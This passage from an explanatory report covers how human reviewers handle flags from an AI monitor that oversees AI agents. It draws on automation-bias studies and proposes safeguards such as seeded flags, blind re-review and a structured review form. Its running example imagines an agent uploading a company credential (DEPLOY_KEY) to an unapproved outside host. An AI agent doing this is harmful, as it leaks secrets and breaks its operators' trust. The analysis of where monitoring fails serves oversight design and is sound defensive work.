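Three of the four who could not report the data said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, but it had been much lower. They may have seen the low value and misremembered it after deciding, so their answers don't prove they failed to notice it at the time. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar memory gaps.

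The student who discounted the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason. Reviewers of flags may discount contradictions more often, because an engineer's ambiguous "go ahead" lets them side with the monitor, whereas the readings in the simulation contradicted the diagnosis outright. The AI judges that deferred to a supposed expert's note often discounted contradictions too.

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow the false diagnosis (2 of 44, or 5%) than those who had not (9 of 44, or 20%). Whether they had received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. With only 11 errors in total, the size of either effect is uncertain.

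Manzey and colleagues also cite two 2008 experiments with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a false diagnosis. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, which reports it as 74% of 23 participants. Of the people who made this error, 80% had not opened all the relevant data and 20% had.

How thoroughly people check explains some of the variation. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants opened an average of 60% of the relevant data for the first nine diagnoses, all of which were correct. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who missed it had opened 49%. In the 2012 experiments, students opened more than 90% of the necessary data, though this was a narrower measure. As people check more thoroughly, a larger share of their errors comes from inattention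 rather than from not looking.

These percentages come from students who worked with an aid for a few hours, and they range from 5% to 74% on much the same task, so none of them is a general rate at which people uphold false flags.

### What a biased check is worth

The earlier calculations for the invented company assumed that a check always gives the right answer. Now suppose that reviewers wrongly uphold a share e of the false flags they check, but still uphold all the true ones. The average return from checking each flag and then suspending the agent if the reviewer upholds it becomes

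p × B − (1 − p) × e × C − k

With a precision (p) of 47%, 5 hours saved by a correct suspension (B), 20 hours lost through a wrongful one (C) and a half-hour check (k), the results are:

| Share of false flags that reviewers uphold | Average return per flag |
|---|---|
| None | 1.85 hours |
| 5% | 1.32 hours |
| 20% | −0.27 hours |
| 43% | −2.71 hours |

Once reviewers uphold more than about 17% of the false flags, the company would do better to ignore the flags altogether.

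Reviewers at this company would probably do better than the students in the first experiment, who had never seen the aid fail. The company's monitor has 47% precision, so more than half of its flags are false, and a reviewer who opens the log regularly will soon learn this. The students' situation is closer to that of a reviewer whose monitor is right 95% of the time. False flags are then rare, but a reviewer who is biased by the flag adds little by checking. If reviewers uphold 43% of the false flags, checking gains only 0.07 hours per flag over suspending every flagged agent without a check, compared with 0.5 hours for a perfect check.

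### A score and four red sentences

In the spacecraft simulation, each diagnosis was either right or wrong. Many reviews also require a judgment of degree, such as how serious an upload was or how good an essay is, and a flag can influence that judgment too.

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from a fictitious AI detector called AcademicCheck, which put the AI-written share of the paper at either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers in each group also saw four sentences of the paper in red, which the report described as needing review. The sentences were formulaic but contained no obvious errors.

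| Report | Score out of 100 | Language, out of 7 | Logical structure, out of 7 | Intention to intervene, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 4.05 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

*Average ratings. Interventions included requiring a revision or asking the student to explain how they wrote the paper.*

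The higher detection rate lowered the average score by almost 13 points, and highlighting lowered it by a further 9. At the 7% rate, highlighting did not significantly change the score, but it lowered the rating for language. Du and colleagues suggest that the percentage makes teachers suspicious of the whole paper, and that the sentences highlighted in red then seem to confirm the suspicion.

Some of this change could be reasonable, since a teacher who believes that software wrote a paper has grounds to give the student less credit for originality. But the rating for logical structure fell from 4.49 to 2.89, even though an argument is equally well structured whoever wrote it. The teachers may not have judged each quality separately. Their ratings for originality, language and structure were so closely related that Du and colleagues treat them mainly as one overall judgment.

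Du and colleagues used only one student paper and extreme detection rates (7% and 87%), and did not have independent raters confirm that the paper was of average quality. The teachers knew nothing about the student, only 16 of them had used a detection tool, and they reported what they would do rather than grading real work. The reports with highlighting always had extra wording too, so the highlighting may not have caused the whole effect. Every teacher saw a report, so it is unclear how much the 87% rate lowered the scores and how much the 7% rate raised them.

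The gap between the two scores without highlighting is about two and a half times the standard deviation within each group, which is very large for an experiment on judgment. It might be much smaller with a detection rate of 40% or 50%, or with a teacher who knows the student's earlier work. The direction of the effect is still relevant to other reviews. The DEPLOY_KEY packet combines a score of 0.93 with a quoted command, much as the detector's report combined 87% with four red sentences. After seeing the score and the command, a reviewer may read an ordinary message elsewhere in the log as a sign of guilt.

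### Whether experience protects reviewers

Experienced reviewers are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they are far from immune. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested category beside each image came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results:

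| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, and their differences in skill showed only when it was wrong. A company that tests its reviewers only on correct flags could therefore conclude that a beginner is as good as an expert.

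Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be swayed by advice they believe comes from AI, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

Wrong advice may mislead people about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If so, replacing the monitor with a confident colleague would not remove the problem.

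Reviewers may also make omission errors, missing what the monitor fails to flag. In another experiment in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a reviewer who opens a session log to check a flagged upload command may be more likely to overlook a second, unflagged upload twenty messages later.

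### Ignoring good alarms

Researchers call the opposite of automation bias disuse, which is when people neglect a system that would have helped them. According to *Humans and Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause. They often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the problem is. The same base-rate effect gives the invented company's less accurate monitor a precision of 8%.

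*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains the cry-wolf effect, known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. In workplaces where accidents are dangerous, designers want to miss as few critical events as possible, so they make alarms respond to very slight deviations. Most alarms are then false, and operators trust them less and respond more slowly and less often.

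Sánchez describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the system before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Someone who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed all the true ones.

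A reviewer can sometimes reasonably skip a full check of flags from an unreliable alarm, because fully checking every flag can take more time than it saves. But it is a mistake to skip even a quick look, or to treat a much more reliable kind of flag the same way.

Some people respond to an unreliable alarm by probability matching, which means acting on roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. If the company's reviewers upheld 47% of its 190 monthly flags without checking which ones were right, they would uphold about 42 true flags and 47 false ones. They would look well calibrated because the share they upheld would match the share that were true, but they would be choosing no better than at random.

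With the values used for suspension, wrongly dismissing a flag does less harm than wrongly upholding one. Even if reviewers dismissed half of the true flags but upheld no false ones, checking would still save 0.68 hours per flag. Wrongly dismissing a flag becomes the worse error when it concerns something far more harmful, such as copying the customer database.

### Underusing a system that is better than its user

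People may also give a system too little weight when it is better than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students act as quality inspectors, who passed or rejected each product based on the length of vertical bars in a picture. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone and then with one of two automated aids, whose advice was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Everyone practised with feedback on each decision, but only half kept receiving it in the main test.

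| | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Worse aid | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

*Approximate share of correct decisions, converted from Wiczorek and Meyer's sensitivity scores on the assumption that both kinds of mistake were equally common.*

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, although they could have reached 90% by copying its answers. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they followed it often enough to lower their accuracy. Feedback helped only the students with the better aid.

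Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate. They feel that they should take some of its advice and also contribute something of their own, whether or not the aid is better than they are. Two results count against another explanation, that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is stronger. Students followed the worse aid even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, and their confidence in their own judgment didn't predict how much they used either aid.

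In earlier research on human advice, experts accepted about 20% of what novices suggested, while novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were given.

Physicians may have underused a better system in a trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

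Copying the better system makes sense only if it is also likely to be better on the case at hand. In the inspection task, the aid and the students judged the same product, but a reviewer may be able to open a security ticket that the monitor never received. The reviewer then has good reason to overrule even a very accurate monitor. If both read the same log for the same facts, overruling the monitor on a hunch will usually make the decision worse.

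### Which mistake to expect

Reviewers' trust in a flag depends most on the mistakes they have seen the monitor make. People who often see false alarms tend to ignore true ones, and people who have never seen a system fail tend to accept its errors. If a company makes its monitor much more precise, reviewers who used to dismiss flags too readily may therefore start to uphold them too readily.

After an aid fails once, people can keep checking its work more thoroughly even when they trust it again. In the second spacecraft experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial level of trust. Yet they went on opening 97% of the necessary data, compared with 92% among students who had not seen it fail. The session lasted only two hours, so it can't show whether the habit would persist through months of correct flags.

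The kind of failure reviewers have experienced matters too. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the participants had seen the aid miss faults during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned that the aid could fail. But both groups followed the aid's later false diagnosis about equally often. So reviewers who know that a monitor misses violations won't necessarily be more sceptical of the flags it does raise.

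Bahner and colleagues contrast this with research from 1996 in which distrust of one function spread to others. It is therefore hard to predict how reviewers will respond to a mixed queue. At the invented company, 9% of the password flags are right, compared with 60% of the repository flags. Some reviewers may learn to treat the two differently, while others may start dismissing both.

People are more likely to accept the system's answer when checking it is difficult. In the first spacecraft experiment, students opened almost 98% of the necessary data for the simplest faults but completed only 91% of the steps for the hardest. Students whose aid also carried out the repair took 21 seconds on average to accept its diagnoses, while the others took 28, and they were more likely to skip the extra tests that the hardest faults required. They did not follow the false diagnosis more often, but each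 group had only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. A button that revokes a key and suspends the agent in one click might likewise make reviewers check less.

Competing work has a similar effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks demand their attention, and that this affects experts as well as beginners. A reviewer who has 190 flags to check on top of a full-time job is in that position. But lack of time can also lead a reviewer to dismiss flags unread, particularly if most of the earlier ones were false.

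Finally, reviewers can't correct either tendency if they never learn whether their decisions were right. At the invented company, a reviewer who upholds a false flag may learn of the mistake only if the engineer objects, and one who dismisses a true flag may not learn of it until someone uses the stolen key.

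## Arranging and testing the review

A company can give its reviewers this feedback by testing them on flags whose correct answers it knows. It can also change what reviewers see before they decide, what it tells them about the monitor, and who else looks at the case.

### Judging the record before seeing the verdict

The simplest change is to hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has looked at the record and written down a provisional view. This is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and enforced pauses serve the same purpose.

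Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. In most versions of the task, a simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two of these versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the other three, which tested the devices, people decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

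| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't remove it, since people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the averages imply that people with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%. The invented company should welcome that tradeoff, because wrongly suspending an agent is four times as bad for it as failing to suspend one that leaks credentials.

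The three devices did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. But deciding first has a practical advantage, because the company can later compare the reviewer's provisional view with the final decision.

Participants found the forcing versions more complicated, and the versions in which they best resisted wrong suggestions tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a layout by asking its reviewers which they prefer may well end up with the one in which they accept the most wrong suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing versions. Their share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise among other participants, from 3% to 6%, could easily be due to chance.

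There is less evidence from professional work, and it is less consistent. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only where the AI is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking can become a formality, or can make people hold on to a mistaken first view. The company can make the first view easier to give up by having reviewers label it provisional and write down what would change it.

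Hiding the heading and score doesn't fully hide the verdict, because reviewers know the monitor flagged every session in the queue. The company can fix this by mixing in some unflagged sessions, so that reviewers can't be sure the monitor found anything in a given session. Adding 20 unflagged sessions to the 190 flagged each month would add about ten hours of review.

### What to show beside the record

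A reviewer can't read every session in full, so the monitor has to point to the relevant passages. It can do that without giving its conclusion.

Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of raters saw different parts of this work or none of it. The main results come from the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. It was right about only 60% of these, so they are a reasonable comparison for a monitor whose flags are often wrong.

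Raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with only the search results and quoted passages. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the passages raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the passages and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt.

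These quotations came from a search for evidence about a sentence, whereas a monitor usually quotes lines that support its flag. The company should therefore have the monitor return passages both for and against the flag. For the DEPLOY_KEY flag, these would include the command, its result, the message that sets the variable, and anything that looks like an approval. The reviewer should also be able to open the rest of the log, because the monitor may have missed the most important line.

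The best display can change as reviewers improve. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% at the start to 82.7% later on. By then, the quoted passages no longer helped, and showing the whole output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, found a similar problem in tasks closer to monitoring, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer among three raters. Some raters saw a model's three most likely answers, each with a short reason. Others worked through a question after a second model had split it into parts and filled in most of them.

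Neither kind of help changed raters' overall accuracy by more than two percentage points. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right, but on questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish cause, although the pattern matches the controlled experiments on automation bias.

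Reasons can still be useful. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, aided by a recommendation system that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the system also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

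When students saw this reasoning without confidence labels, they accepted 91% of correct recommendations instead of 85% and decided about a second faster. The share of wrong recommendations they rejected barely changed (73% instead of 72%), even though the display contained the mistakes. The reasoning improved students' overall accuracy by making them more willing to agree with a system that was usually right.

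Half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had set the highly confident recommendations to be right 90% of the time and the somewhat confident ones 60%, and had told the students so. Students relied more on the highly confident recommendations, accepting more of the correct ones but rejecting only 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 74% when the system was somewhat confident. Overall, the labels made no difference to the students' accuracy. The company's 0.93 is uncalibrated, so it is unlikely to improve accuracy either.

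If a company's main problem is that reviewers uphold false flags, reviewers should see the monitor's reasons after making a provisional judgment. They can then use the reasons to catch anything they missed. Each reason should link to the message it relies on. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

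### What to tell and teach reviewers

Reviewers should know how often flags are wrong, but knowing this won't make them better at finding the wrong ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with the help of a detection system that raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. The researchers told half the participants which rate applied. Those participants trusted the system more and changed their own standard less when the rate changed, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

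Reviewers should see the measured precision for each kind of flag, since a false positive rate of 0.1% makes a monitor sound almost infallible.

A warning about errors may work better than a reminder of responsibility. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it didn't recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

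One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was therefore essential. Another read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. The first group checked more than people given only basic instructions, but the second did not, even though its members reported feeling more responsible.

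In *Check the box!*, people who opened more of the applicants' details tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so these figures don't prove that a warning improves decisions. An earlier study that Kupfer and colleagues cite did find that people made better decisions when the researchers made them responsible for their overall performance. Responsibility for being right may motivate people more than responsibility under a legal article. Either message is easy to add, but the company shouldn't expect it to replace practice.

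Practice has to include the kinds of mistakes that reviewers will meet. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who trained with faults that the system missed were better at noticing later misses, but not at rejecting a false diagnosis. Between alarms, they checked the gauges about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for people who trained without misses. After experiencing one miss in the main test, the second group noticed later misses almost as well as the first.

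Training with false diagnoses had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by the same research group. Participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each function of a system and the ways it can fail.

A company that trains reviewers only on violations the monitor missed would therefore leave them unprepared for false flags. Trainers can use the 140 false flags from the company's verified sample. They should choose cases that reviewers get wrong for different reasons, such as a quotation out of context, an approval in another system or a log that merges two sessions. They should also include some true flags, so that reviewers don't learn to dismiss everything.

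### Second reviewers and time per case

Suppose that reviewers at the invented company uphold 98% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones. Of the 190 monthly flags, 90 are true and 100 are false, so the reviewers uphold 88 true flags and 40 false ones. These 128 upheld flags are about 67% of all flags, and about 31% of them are wrong.

The company could require a second reviewer to confirm each upheld flag. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently, 86 true flags and 16 false ones remain, so about 16% of the confirmed flags are wrong. If the second reviewer instead repeats three-quarters of the first one's mistakes, 30 false flags remain, and about 26% are wrong.

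| Review before suspending an agent | Average return per flag |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who upholds 40% of false flags | −2.4 hours |
| Two such reviewers who share three-quarters of their mistakes | −1.8 hours |
| Two such reviewers with independent mistakes | −0.3 hours |
| One reviewer who upholds 10% of false flags | 0.7 hours |

*Values for B, C and k as before, with another half hour for each flag that reaches a second reviewer.*

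This company would therefore gain more from improving the first review than from adding a second. A second reviewer is more useful for rare and damaging actions, such as a report to the police, where half an hour is little compared with what is at stake. The law is also most likely to require two people for such actions, as the AI Act does for biometric identification.

Combining independent human judgments can improve accuracy a lot. In the Google DeepMind study, individual raters were right about 75% of the time on the full set of sentences, and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the difficult sentences, with quoted evidence, the majority vote raised accuracy from about 75% to 84.5%. However, reviewing every flag five times would take the company 475 hours a month, about three times one person's working hours.

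A person may also add more independent information than another AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of unassisted raters and a model correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the two models. But the raters' errors became more like the model's when the model helped them. A second reviewer should therefore start from the record and see neither the monitor's verdict nor the first reviewer's decision.

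When the two reviewers disagree, someone has to return to the record. Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's, mostly based on how confident each was. For one of the models, always choosing the right answer would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But even the best rules were, on average, slightly less accurate than whichever of the human or the model was more accurate alone.

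More time per case doesn't reliably help either. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent on a question didn't consistently make them more accurate. With a minimum of ten minutes per flag, reviewers could leave the log open for ten minutes without reading it more closely. It makes more sense to specify which parts of the record a reviewer must open before each action and allow enough time for that.

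Checking can also take longer than the work it checks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them. A company that leaves those hours out of its reported time savings will be tempted to cut them.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

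Managers often judge a review process by how often reviewers agree with the monitor, because they can count that without opening any records. All three processes below have the same agreement rate as the invented company's:

| Precision of the monitor | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | All flags upheld | Upheld flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 98% | 2% | 67% | 1% |
| 47% | 98% | 40% | 67% | 31% |
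| 47% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

In the first row, skilled reviewers check a fairly good monitor. In the last row, reviewers uphold two-thirds of flags at random. An uphold rate of 95% would be no more reassuring, since it could come from excellent reviewers with an excellent monitor or from reviewers who uphold almost any flag.

The company can learn more from how often reviewers agree with the monitor once it knows the monitor's precision, the share of flags that are true. If only 90 of 190 flags are true and reviewers uphold 128, at least 38 of the upheld flags must be wrong. But an agreement rate that matches the precision doesn't show that reviewers judged correctly, because reviewers who upheld exactly 90 flags might have picked them at random.

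Agreement between two reviewers has the same weakness. If both approve every flag from the evidence packet, they agree 100% of the time.

### Seeded flags

A company can test reviewers by adding seeded flags to the queue, which are flags whose correct answers it already knows. True seeded flags show how many violations reviewers dismiss, and false ones show how many false flags they uphold.

Suppose the company places 50 true and 100 false seeded flags in the queue over a year. Reviewers uphold 49 of the true flags, or 98% (95% interval about 90% to nearly 100%), and 40 of the false ones, or 40% (31% to 50%). Reviewing all 150 takes 75 hours. If there were only 20 false flags and reviewers upheld eight, the interval would run from 22% to 61%. The company should therefore pool results across reviewers rather than rank individuals on a few cases.

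Seeded flags have to resemble real ones, or they won't measure how carefully reviewers check real flags. If the false ones all contain a key named "dummy", reviewers will reject nearly all of them and look far more careful than they are. Reviewers will also take more trouble over a flag they recognise as a test than over an ordinary one.

The mine-detection experiment is a good model. Knocton and colleagues inserted computer-generated mines into sonar images so that they knew the right answers. To make each mine match its image, they measured the image's noise, applied the same noise to the mine, and then inserted it with a shadow and highlight that suited the scene.

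The company could do something similar by inserting an upload into a copy of a real session and running its monitor on the result, so that the packet contains a genuine score and quotation. It must also add matching entries to the copies of the traffic record and the key-issuing system that reviewers consult. Otherwise the most careful reviewers will check those sources and notice that something is wrong. It would be easier to reuse flags the company has already verified, with new names and dates, but reviewers may remember them.

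Seeded flags should have the same headings as the real queue and include both easy and difficult cases. They should be few enough that they don't change what reviewers expect. A dozen or so a month would make up about 6% of the queue. Someone outside the review team has to remove each one before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the test could get a real agent suspended or a real engineer accused, which is the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

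The company can check whether its seeded flags are realistic by using them to predict how often reviewers will uphold real flags. If 47% of real flags are correct, and reviewers uphold 98% of correct flags and 40% of false ones, they should uphold about 67% of real flags overall. If they actually uphold 85%, they are probably upholding about 73% of the false flags the monitor raises, and the seeded false flags are too easy or too recognisable.

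Seeded flags also provide feedback that ordinary cases lack. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team and having reviewers state how confident they are before and after checking. Reviewers who are very confident and often wrong may have stopped paying attention. These suggestions are not experimental results, but both are easy to try.

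### Blind re-review and unflagged sessions

Seeded flags contain only the mistakes that someone thought of, whereas blind re-review uses real cases. The company draws closed cases at random, from both upheld and dismissed flags, and a person who doesn't know the verdict or the earlier decision re-examines each one. Where the two decisions differ, a third person settles the case with further evidence, such as the traffic record.

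At the invented company, a re-review of 60 upheld flags might find 19 (32%) that were wrong, with a 95% interval of 21% to 44%. Sixty dismissed flags would contain only about two that were true. The sample must still include dismissed flags, because re-examining only upheld ones would teach reviewers that dismissing a flag is always safe.

Re-review misses any error that both reviewers make. If both rely on a session log that merges two sessions, both will uphold the flag, so at least some re-reviewers should begin with an independent source. Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who are less used to trusting the system. However, outsiders may need more time and may not know what an ordinary build looks like.

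Neither test covers violations that the monitor never flagged. A random sample of unflagged sessions finds very few of these, so the company should also look where violations are more likely. Suppose that 2,000 unflagged sessions a month both load a credential and send data to an outside host, and that eight of the ten missed violations are among them. A random sample of 500 of these sessions would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the eight, and would take 25 hours to check at three minutes per session. The company would still need a small random sample of the other unflagged sessions to estimate how many violations they contain.

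The company can mix some of these unflagged sessions into the review queue. This keeps reviewers from assuming that every session contains a violation, and they may occasionally find one that the monitor missed.

### A review form for the DEPLOY_KEY flag

A review form can set the order of these steps. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that forensic mental health experts need structured, external safeguards because being aware of their own bias is not enough. It recommends a version of linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner sees information.

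In this example, the reviewer has opened the session log but is still waiting for other evidence.

| Entry | The reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| **Before the verdict appears** | |
| Question | Did a credential leave the company in this session? |
| Opened, and what it contained | Message 12: the engineer asks the agent to publish the build. Message 38: DEPLOY_KEY comes from the company's store of secrets. Message 41: the upload command. Message 42: the server accepts the file. Key-issuing system: the key is active. |
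| Innocent explanations considered | Dummy key: no. Refused command: no. Approved supplier: build-relay is not on the list. Approval elsewhere: no security ticket found. |
| Provisional view | A working key probably left the company, about 85% |
| **After the verdict appears** | |
| Anything new in the monitor's reasons | No |
| Not opened, and why | Outbound traffic record: the network team will send it tomorrow. Supplier contracts: requested. The engineer has not replied yet. |
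| Decision | Revoke the key now. Block uploads to build-relay for 48 hours. Don't suspend the agent yet. Make no finding about the engineer. |
| What would weaken the case | The traffic record shows no upload at that time. A contract shows that build-relay belongs to the supplier that issued the key. The engineer names a ticket that permits the upload. |
| What would justify suspension | The traffic record matches the log, and neither the contracts nor the engineer's reply reveals any permission |
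| Next step | Review again before the block ends. If the traffic record is still missing, record the case as unresolved. |

The reviewer has to write down what each part of the record contained, because a tick beside "message 38" would prove only that someone opened it. If the reviewer upholds a false flag, an auditor can compare these notes with the log to see whether the reviewer never looked at the relevant part, misread it, or read it correctly and still sided with the monitor.

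The 85% estimate is above the 80% threshold for suspension, but the reviewer waits because suspension also requires asking the team concerned. Revoking the key does not need to wait, since the company can issue a new one the same day. The form would be a waste of time for a flag that the company will only log.
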